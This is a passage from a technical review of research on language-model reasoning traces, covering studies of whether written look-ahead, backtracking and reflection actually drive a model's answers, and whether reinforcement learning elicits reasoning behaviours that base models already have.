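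There are other reasons for caution. The score of a position after the model's own move already counts the opponent's open threes, so even the myopic rule accounts for obvious threats. The full-tree rule also compares moves searched to different depths in the trace, which may add noise. A test that doesn't depend on scoring positions would be more convincing.

### Cutting branches out of the trace

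Chen and colleagues ran such a test on three of the models. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph of a trace by its role, such as describing the board, analysing a particular first move and its consequences (a branch), or announcing the final decision. The researchers deleted certain paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model that had written it, and made that model name a move without further reasoning.

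The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models. For the last column, the researchers did the same to the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen.

| What they removed | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
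| The same, with depth-1 and depth-2 paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

Deleting the trace's text about the chosen move often changes the model's choice, while deleting a branch about another move almost never does. Nearly all of this effect comes from the paragraphs that mention only first moves. When those are restored, the model returns to its original choice, even though the opponent's replies and its own counter-replies are still missing. A trace can therefore influence the move even when the model hardly uses the deeper search written in it.

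The editing can also miss the influence of deeper analysis. A sentence such as "this move looks strong" counts as depth 1 because it mentions only a first move, but the model may have written it because of the deeper analysis just before it. Deleting that analysis afterwards would leave the sentence in place, so the analysis could still affect the answer through it. The prediction rules help here because they test whether the chosen move fits the deeper positions in the tree, and it usually doesn't.

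After losing the whole branch, the models still kept their move in 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of turns, so the branch wasn't necessary for the choice on those turns. The opening description of the board was still there and may have pointed to the same move. The network may also have found the move again in the few forward passes it had left.

Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might ignore their own look-ahead. Attention may be poor at carrying values back through a long text. The models may have learned other rules of thumb, such as reacting to the most obvious threat. Ignoring deep positions may also be sensible, because a model that makes mistakes when it imagines a board will make more with every further move. They also point out that models aren't penalized for writing analysis that doesn't affect their decision, so training does little to remove it.

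All of this evidence comes from one game, and the analysis does not include the strongest proprietary models. The pattern still contrasts sharply with that of the chess network Leela, which looks several moves ahead without writing anything.

### Sentences that change the course of a solution

Deleting text from a finished trace shows what the model needs at the end, but not which sentences sent the reasoning in one direction instead of another. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looks for those sentences by having the model continue many times from each sentence in a trace.

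They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one right and one wrong solution, with about 144 sentences on average. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. From the second set they used only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers,

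Σ *p*′(*a*) ln [*p*′(*a*) / *p*(*a*)],

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* with the original sentence, *p*′(*a*) is its probability with a different one, and the sum covers all answers. If a sentence has no effect, the result is zero. If it raises the probability of one answer from 40% to 80%, and there is only one other answer, the result is about 0.38.

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt (which includes backtracking) matter more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. The two results are compatible. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but a different plan leads to different calculations, and once the model has decided to do a calculation, the outcome is largely settled.

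In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. The model's chance of ending up with the right answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model plans to convert the number to decimal first. It calculates 419,430 and gets 19 binary digits, which conflicts with 20, so it checks both calculations and finally explains the leading zero. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 would miss that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

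Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking the sentence in which the model decides to recheck the 20 markedly changed its predictions for the sentence that notes the conflict and the one that explains it, so the written backtracking helped produce the later reasoning in this trace.

The sample is small, and the selection favours text that matters. The model was unsure about all ten problems, and the analysis leaves out everything after the point where it had settled on an answer. Resampling can also underestimate a sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025), which extends the method, reports that models often regenerate a deleted idea a few sentences later. It therefore measures a sentence's effect in continuations where the idea never returns. (This wasn't a problem in the four-in-a-row experiment,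 since the models had no room to write more reasoning.)

### Second thoughts after a first answer

The model in the base-16 problem proposed a wrong answer and then corrected it. Kang, Deng and colleagues measured how often this happens in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and used a language model to find every line that gave a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

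More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they spent most of their tokens reaching a first answer.

In these figures, reflection rarely changes the answer, partly because most first answers are already right, but a few reflections matter a good deal. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector noticed a first answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue reduced the share of wrong answers from 19.1% to 15.3%, which is about a fifth of the errors, though some of the difference may come from the detector stopping the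 model too early.

The definition also leaves out much of what this report calls search. If a model abandons one approach and starts another before it has an answer, Kang and colleagues count both as part of the first try. Their result concerns checking after an answer, so it provides little evidence about the search that leads to one.

Reflections were more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues made six training sets by cutting long solutions off after the first through sixth candidate answers. They trained two ordinary models on each set, using the same number of tokens every time. The models trained on the longest solutions were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't make the models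 better at correcting themselves. The researchers suspect that solutions with many reflections show a model several ways to approach the same problem, which helps it choose well the first time.

### Answers that a probe can read early

If a model has settled on an answer before writing it, a probe may be able to find that answer in the activations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a trace was correct, rather than what the answer would be. On MATH problems, for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights, the probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 84% of the time.

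The probes also worked before the model had written the answer. Their accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through the text leading up to the answer to about 69% at the halfway point, and peaked at 79% when the answer appeared. These numbers are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the best probe. An early signal might also reflect the problem's difficulty rather than any assessment of the coming answer.

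When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer reached 85%, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.6% to 88.2%. The activations therefore contained information that the model could have used to stop sooner. The probes transferred poorly between mathematics and logic puzzles, which suggests that they don't detect a general signal of correctness.

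In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. One method used a probe that combines activations from all the positions so far. In another, they cut the trace off and forced the model to answer. In the third, a separate language model read the text so far and predicted the answer, or declined if the text didn't yet point to one.

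On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text became as accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident in the same option from the first step to the last.

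On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed over the trace, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged somewhat behind its activations even on the hard questions.

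Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. A small model may need to write a page of reasoning to answer a question that a large model can answer in one forward pass. When the researchers tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions, the probe was less able to read the answer at the start of the trace. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

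Boppana and colleagues also examined whether turning points, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, were performative. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. Turning points occurred 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. The researchers conclude that turning points reflect real uncertainty, and their summary states that these occur "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift. However, their figures show only that turning points are about twice as common in the traces without consistently high confidence. The turning points also did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

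In individual cases, the probe's prediction can closely match the written reasoning. For a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2, so stopping at that point would have kept the wrong answer. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

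### What exactly does the probe read?

A probe may predict the final answer early in a trace even though the model has not yet settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model often names several candidates in its trace, and that just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. The probe may be detecting the next word instead of the final answer.

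One test of this used reasoning puzzles in which a model considers several possible answers. Two probes were trained at the position just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, where chance was 18.6%. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy at chance 16 tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

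The same researchers found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe predicted the final answer much more accurately than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting the model's choice and not simply solving the question.

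The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the probe and the positions probed, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because several probes didn't train properly. Still, the multiple-choice result supports the main finding of Boppana and colleagues, and the puzzle result shows that it doesn't always hold. Neither experiment establishes when a model commits to an answer. Han and colleagues tried to test this by steering the activations, but their method had no effect even where the model writes its answer, so they drew no conclusion.

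### Training on traces from the wrong problem

The strongest case that the written search does not decide the answer comes from models that learned to write irrelevant traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training texts contained the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path.

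A\* gives each square *n* the score

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start and *h*(*n*) is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. It always continues from the open square with the lowest score. If the start is at (2, 3) and the goal at (5, 7), the start scores 0 + 3 + 4 = 7. The square to the right, (3, 3), scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the one to the left scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the search turns right first. Because every step follows a fixed rule, a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid run of the algorithm, which is impossible for a trace in ordinary language.

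Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. The researchers then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on types of maze that were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the traces more valid. Trace length was largely unrelated to how much searching a maze required.

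*Position* (2025), by the same research group, concludes that people should stop describing such text as reasoning or thinking. It warns that the habit is wishful and creates false confidence.

For the maze models, there is strong evidence that the written search doesn't decide the answer. A trace from another maze contains nothing about the walls of the maze being solved, so its content can't be what helps. The extra tokens may instead work like the filler text that helped Claude Opus 4.5 with competition problems.

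The maze result may not apply to large reasoning models. It shows that a model can learn to do without a meaningful trace, but not how a model trained on meaningful text uses one. When Chen and colleagues deleted the branch about the chosen move, three large models often changed their move, and when Bogdan and colleagues replaced a planning sentence, the distribution of answers shifted. The content of those traces therefore made a difference. Large models also learn from human writing, in which the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion, whereas the mismatched traces in the maze experiment were unrelated to the answers.

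Irrelevant text also can't replace written intermediate results on serial tasks such as repeated squaring. The maze models, however, evidently computed most of what they needed in their activations while they wrote out the path. On tasks like the mazes, a trace can improve accuracy even when it is unrelated to the problem.

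## Were backtracking and verification already in the base model?

The maze models learned to write searches by imitating the records of a search program. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model that had received no such demonstrations after pretraining but still began to check its work and change its approach. Reinforcement learning might have taught it these habits, or the base model might already have had them and reinforcement learning made them more common.

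### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. It then used the same loop that *Mini-R1* runs on Countdown, at a far larger scale, with rewards for correctness and format and a training algorithm called GRPO.

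As training went on, the model got more answers right and its responses grew longer. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had already written.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. The models they examined included DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 models used in many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. The "aha moment" may therefore be the point at which a rare existing behaviour became common enough to notice.

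They also found that GRPO has a bias that can make wrong answers progressively longer, so longer responses are not in themselves a sign that a model has learned to reflect. In its original form, the algorithm averages the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then receives a quarter of the penalty it would in one of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones.

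### Two base models and one puzzle

If base models can already reflect, those that reflect more should gain more from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave the same reinforcement learning on Countdown to two base models with three billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started at a similarly low level, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30, when its responses became much longer and more accurate.

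The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' texts. Besides verification and backtracking, there were two that the 65 puzzle can illustrate:

- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate aim, as in "first make a number somewhat above 65".
- Backward chaining is working from the target, as in "65 + 19 = 84, so make 84 from 36, 55 and 7".

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed them more often than the smaller Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

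Gandhi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts. In their experiments, the model made four attempts at each puzzle. If it backtracks in one attempt out of a hundred, it will backtrack on about one puzzle in 25. If it does so in one attempt out of ten thousand, it will backtrack on only about one puzzle in 2,500. In either case, training can reward the attempt only if it succeeds.

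To test this explanation, they trained the models briefly on the missing behaviours before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. The training examples were Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show particular behaviours. Llama models primed with examples that included backtracking then improved as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Two controls used examples with no reasoning, one with an empty chain of thought and the other with placeholder tokens that matched the real examples in length. Llama models primed on these reached only 30–35%, so longer responses alone were not enough.

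Another set of priming examples showed the right behaviours but contained only wrong solutions. Llama did just as well after priming on these as after priming on correct ones. The reward already separates right answers from wrong ones, so the examples only have to get the model to try behaviours it would otherwise almost never try. When the examples showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

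Priming on Countdown solutions might help only with Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general text. They sampled 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing and found that behaviours such as backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then used one of the collections to build two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and the other with almost none. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets into questions, thoughts and answers, so they differed mainly in the behaviours. After further pretraining on the rich set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but it improved little after pretraining on the other set.

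The answer depends on the base model. Qwen-2.5-3B had the behaviours, and Llama-3.2-3B mostly lacked them but could acquire them from a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining. The evidence comes from small models and one game, and other tasks may call for other behaviours. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same framework to other base models, but replaced backward chaining, which was not relevant to its tasks, with enumeration (going through all the cases).

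Counting behaviours in text can also miss a change in how a model carries them out. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment and stopped when it had the right one. It must still have compared each result with the target, but inside the network instead of in the text, as the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues analysed did with a few attention heads.

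### A direction that only the trained model uses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of backtracking in a model's activations. They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate traces written by a stronger model (distillation).

They had the reasoning model write 300 traces, and another language model marked where it backtracked. They then ran these traces through the base model and recorded its activations in the tenth of its 32 layers. From these they computed a steering vector:

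*v* = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation overall).

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Any signal there comes before the word "Wait", so it could help produce that word.

Adding this vector to the reasoning model's activations made the model backtrack much more. The vector worked about as well as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (identical directions give 1, unrelated ones about 0). But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

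The base model therefore contains a signal that tends to precede backtracking, but it lacks the connection from that signal to the behaviour. The vector does more than make the word "wait" more likely, and Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract. It may represent uncertainty about the previous step, but they didn't establish this. On their account, the model learns during reasoning training to use a representation it already had to produce new behaviour, so the training is partly elicitation and partly new learning.

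The result has several weaknesses. The researchers measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so they would have missed any backtracking that the base model expressed differently. Adding random noise to the reasoning model's activations also produced more "Wait", though less than the vector did. The direction is active throughout ordinary text, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism. The researchers tested only one pair of models, and its reasoning model had learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

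### Steering a base model into reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models and found a large difference between reinforcement learning and imitation.

The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations. The categories came from an auxiliary network similar to, but much smaller than, the one that found "rabbit" in Claude's activations. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning step.

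They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and the software adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The base model still produces the token. If the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model must have been able to carry out the steps but not to choose when to use them.

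Three of the pairs share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On the MATH-500 competition problems, they compare as follows:

| Reasoning model | How it learned | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |
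| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

On three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new kinds of step. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, whereas a distilled model is trained to copy a teacher that may work quite differently. For the distilled pair that Ward and colleagues also studied, the hybrid closed essentially none of the gap, which fits their finding that the base model didn't respond to the vector.

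In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only 5–12% of the tokens. Controls on two of these pairs show that its gains depended on both the trained vectors and the choice of category at each position. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in those tests. It closed 20–28% when the category at each position was random, and it did worse than the base model alone when random directions replaced the trained vectors.

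The average of 76% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it includes very small models with little to recover. The smallest pair had a gap of nine points on MATH-500, and the hybrid closed 95% of it. For the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the hybrid closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder sets. The hybrid therefore lacks a substantial part of what these larger models had learned. The low figures for distilled models could also mean, as the researchers acknowledge, that they failed to find good vectors for those models.

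All four models trained by reinforcement learning come from the Qwen2.5 family, which Gandhi and colleagues had found to show these behaviours unusually often. A Llama base model trained the same way might give a different result.

### Two tokens at the start of a response

The hybrid needs a trained reasoning model to guide it at every step. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a base model can do without a guide. The researchers fixed only the first two tokens of the model's response and left its weights and prompt unchanged.

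If 834 students take music and they make up two-thirds of a school, the school has 1,251 students. When the response of Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, to this problem begins with a new line and the word "Answer", the model immediately gives 1,002. When the response begins with a blank line and "Okay", the model restates the problem, works through it in 335 tokens and gets the right answer.

To find such openings, the researchers took the 20 that the base model was most likely to write on a sample of problems. For each problem, they sampled 16 responses starting with each opening, and they kept the opening whose responses agreed most often on the final answer. This method requires no answer key. It selected the blank line and "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" and a comma for Qwen3-14B. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt.

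| Base model and test | No fixed opening | Fixed opening | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10% | 30% | 27% |

On MATH-500, two tokens did as much as reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems they did as much for Qwen but only about half as much for Olmo. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.)

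Reinforcement learning itself makes these openings more common. In Olmo-3-7B, it raised the probability of the blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. On identical text, the base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and much less afterwards.

Nearly all of the trained Olmo model's gain over the base model on the MATH-500 problems came from how the response started. The base model solved 41.7% of the problems on its own and 77.7% when it continued from an opening written by the trained model. The trained model solved 75.1% on its own and 43.7% when it continued from an opening written by the base model.

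Extra length doesn't explain the effect. Opening with "Okay" increased the average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the "Okay" responses and scored below the model with no fixed opening. Ten randomly chosen openings didn't help much either, scoring between 27% and 47%. The opening does change how often the model writes phrases that signal checking, which appeared in 97% of the responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To".

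### Where the openings get their effect

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of the word "Okay", which contains no advice about mathematics, to Olmo's published training data. The last part of pretraining, often called mid-training, used a selected mixture of texts that included other models' reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association causes the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mixture and repeated a shortened version of mid-training. Before the edit, the model solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems when its response opened with a blank line and "Chicken". After the edit, it solved 37.2% with the same opening, close to the 38.3% for "Okay". The model still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose"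 then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

"Okay" kept its effect even though the edited mixture no longer contained the word, possibly because it already had some of that effect before mid-training. The data edit shows that mid-training can create such a cue, but it doesn't show that all of a base model's reasoning comes from mid-training.

In these experiments, reflection that was already in the base model may not have come only from ordinary human writing. Olmo-3-7B had been trained on many traces from reasoning models before its own reinforcement learning began, so some of its checking was an imitation of models that had already learned to check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Olmo's version of it followed the same recipe, but their base models may have had very different exposure to such traces.

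The effect of the cues depends on their position and on the model. Accuracy was 38% without a cue and around 70% when the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response. Inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to 23–30%. By then, the response was already established as another kind of text. None of the openings they tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with Llama's poor results in the Countdown experiment.

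### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) compared several explanations on one pair of models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without any worked examples, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. The researchers then tried several interventions on the base model and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain each one recovered.

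They first tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's preferences, making likely texts likelier. Karan and Du (2025) had proposed a way to do this without training, called power sampling. It draws whole responses with a probability proportional to

*p*(response)<sup>α</sup>,

where *p* is the probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

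Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, which differs from sharpening each token. Suppose a response can start with token A, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six equally likely continuations, or with token B, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Sharpening the first token alone with α = 4 would raise A's probability to 0.84. But each complete response starting with A has a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the one starting with B, so power sampling picks B about 98% of the time. It favours first tokens that lead to a few likely responses over those that lead to many unlikely ones. Because there are too many possible responses to list, the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and uses the probabilities to decide which version to keep.

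Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, however, it raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. It did not consistently help on AIME. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. These results apply to one setting of the method and a limit of 8,192 tokens, but they count against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes the model more reliably produce what was already most likely under the base model.

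The next intervention worked much better. At each position, software compares the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the software inserts the trained model's token, and the base model continues from there. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions. The table shows the results on the AIME problems for this and some simpler interventions.

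| Intervention on the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Insert the trained model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Insert "Wait" after certain section headings | 4.48% | Below zero |

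The 90.5% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for this pair and two others, one of which includes a Llama model.

Every response with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. This word alone recovered 35% of the gain, so the effect that Wang and colleagues found also appears here. But the tokens borrowed later added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. The choice of problems probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, since on AIME, for Olmo too, the opening produced only about half the gain that reinforcement learning did.

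### Why inserting "Wait" does not work

The most visible change in the trained model is how often it writes "Wait". In one successful response, the base model reached a total of 404 + 405 = 809. The trained model supplied the next token, "Wait", and the base model then wrote that it needed to avoid double-counting.

Zhang and colleagues studied where the base and trained models disagreed and wrote simple rules to imitate the trained model by inserting the same words in similar places. Every rule that forced a word made the base model worse. Inserting "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five likeliest tokens gave 6.25% accuracy, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly that often. Inserting it by rule after an "Alright" opening lowered accuracy to 0.26%. Inserting a pause in the wrong place can interrupt reasoning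 that was going well.

Words like "Wait" were also a small share of the replacements the base model borrowed. The researchers examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 of its own attempts. Openings, pauses and similar words made up 2.6% of the replacements, which fits the modest effect of blocking such words in trained models. About three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and others changed formatting, pronouns or numbers. Many of these probably made no difference, but the researchers did not test them individually.

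### What a small difference can show

Two models can agree on nearly every token and still differ greatly in the problems they solve, because most tokens in a solution are almost fully determined by the tokens before them. After "404 + 405 =", for example, any competent model writes 809. A difference at 4% of tokens therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds very little.

The agreement also depends on the text so far, because each borrowed token becomes part of the base model's input and can change everything it writes afterwards. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the responses with borrowed tokens, but those responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice as long as the 3,248 the base model averaged on its own.

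In a response of that length, 4% is about 250 tokens, which is still a lot of decisions. If each only settled a choice between two equally likely options, together they would contribute 250 bits, enough to single out one text among 2<sup>250</sup>. The useful amount is surely much smaller, since so many replacements are paraphrases. Still, the trained model reads all the preceding text before every choice, and its tokens can pass on information it has computed about the particular problem.

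A fixed opening such as "Okay" is the same for every problem and contains no information about any of them, so whatever the base model does after it must come from the base model. The openings are therefore the clearest case of elicitation. The benefit of the later borrowed tokens is harder to interpret because they differ from problem to problem. They might prompt the base model to use a skill it already has, or they might supply part of the solution. The steering vectors of Venhoff and colleagues fall between these two cases. There are only 5 to 15 of them, too few to spell out an answer, but a trained model picks one at each disagreement after reading the text.

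The experiments establish most firmly that base models such as Qwen's can carry out the individual steps. They can calculate, check a total and start again when something leads them to do so. In search terms, they can generate candidates and test them. The trained model is better at choosing which candidate to pursue and when to test, and much of the difficulty of a search lies in these choices. For example, a Countdown player who can add and subtract perfectly must still choose among 24 possible first moves.

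Part of this judgement may already exist in the base model. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the positions where the base and trained models' predictions differ most, using mainly the base model's own confidence. Given one such position and one other, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 97% of the time. The base model's confidence is thus measurably low where the trained model would choose differently. Ward and colleagues similarly found that a signal preceding backtracking exists in a base model that doesn't act on it. However, using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of what the trained model's tokens did.

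Borrowed tokens also produced something that neither model achieved alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%, a pattern at the centre of a dispute about whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model is not. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole response gave only 61.45%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. One likely reason is variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the trained model wrote 3.2 different openings on average, the base model 15.6, and the base model with borrowed tokens 9.7. The trained model's choices seem to be useful even on problems where its own habits are too uniform to reach a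 solution. (The comparison allows equal numbers of attempts, but borrowing tokens means running both models at every step.)

A more selective experiment could test whether reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing. Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing only the reflective words, at the positions where the trained model would write them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. If the well-timed words recovered most of the later gain, that would support Venhoff and colleagues' account. If they recovered little, the gain would have to come from the many ordinary words, and it would be harder to say that the trained model had mainly learned when to check.

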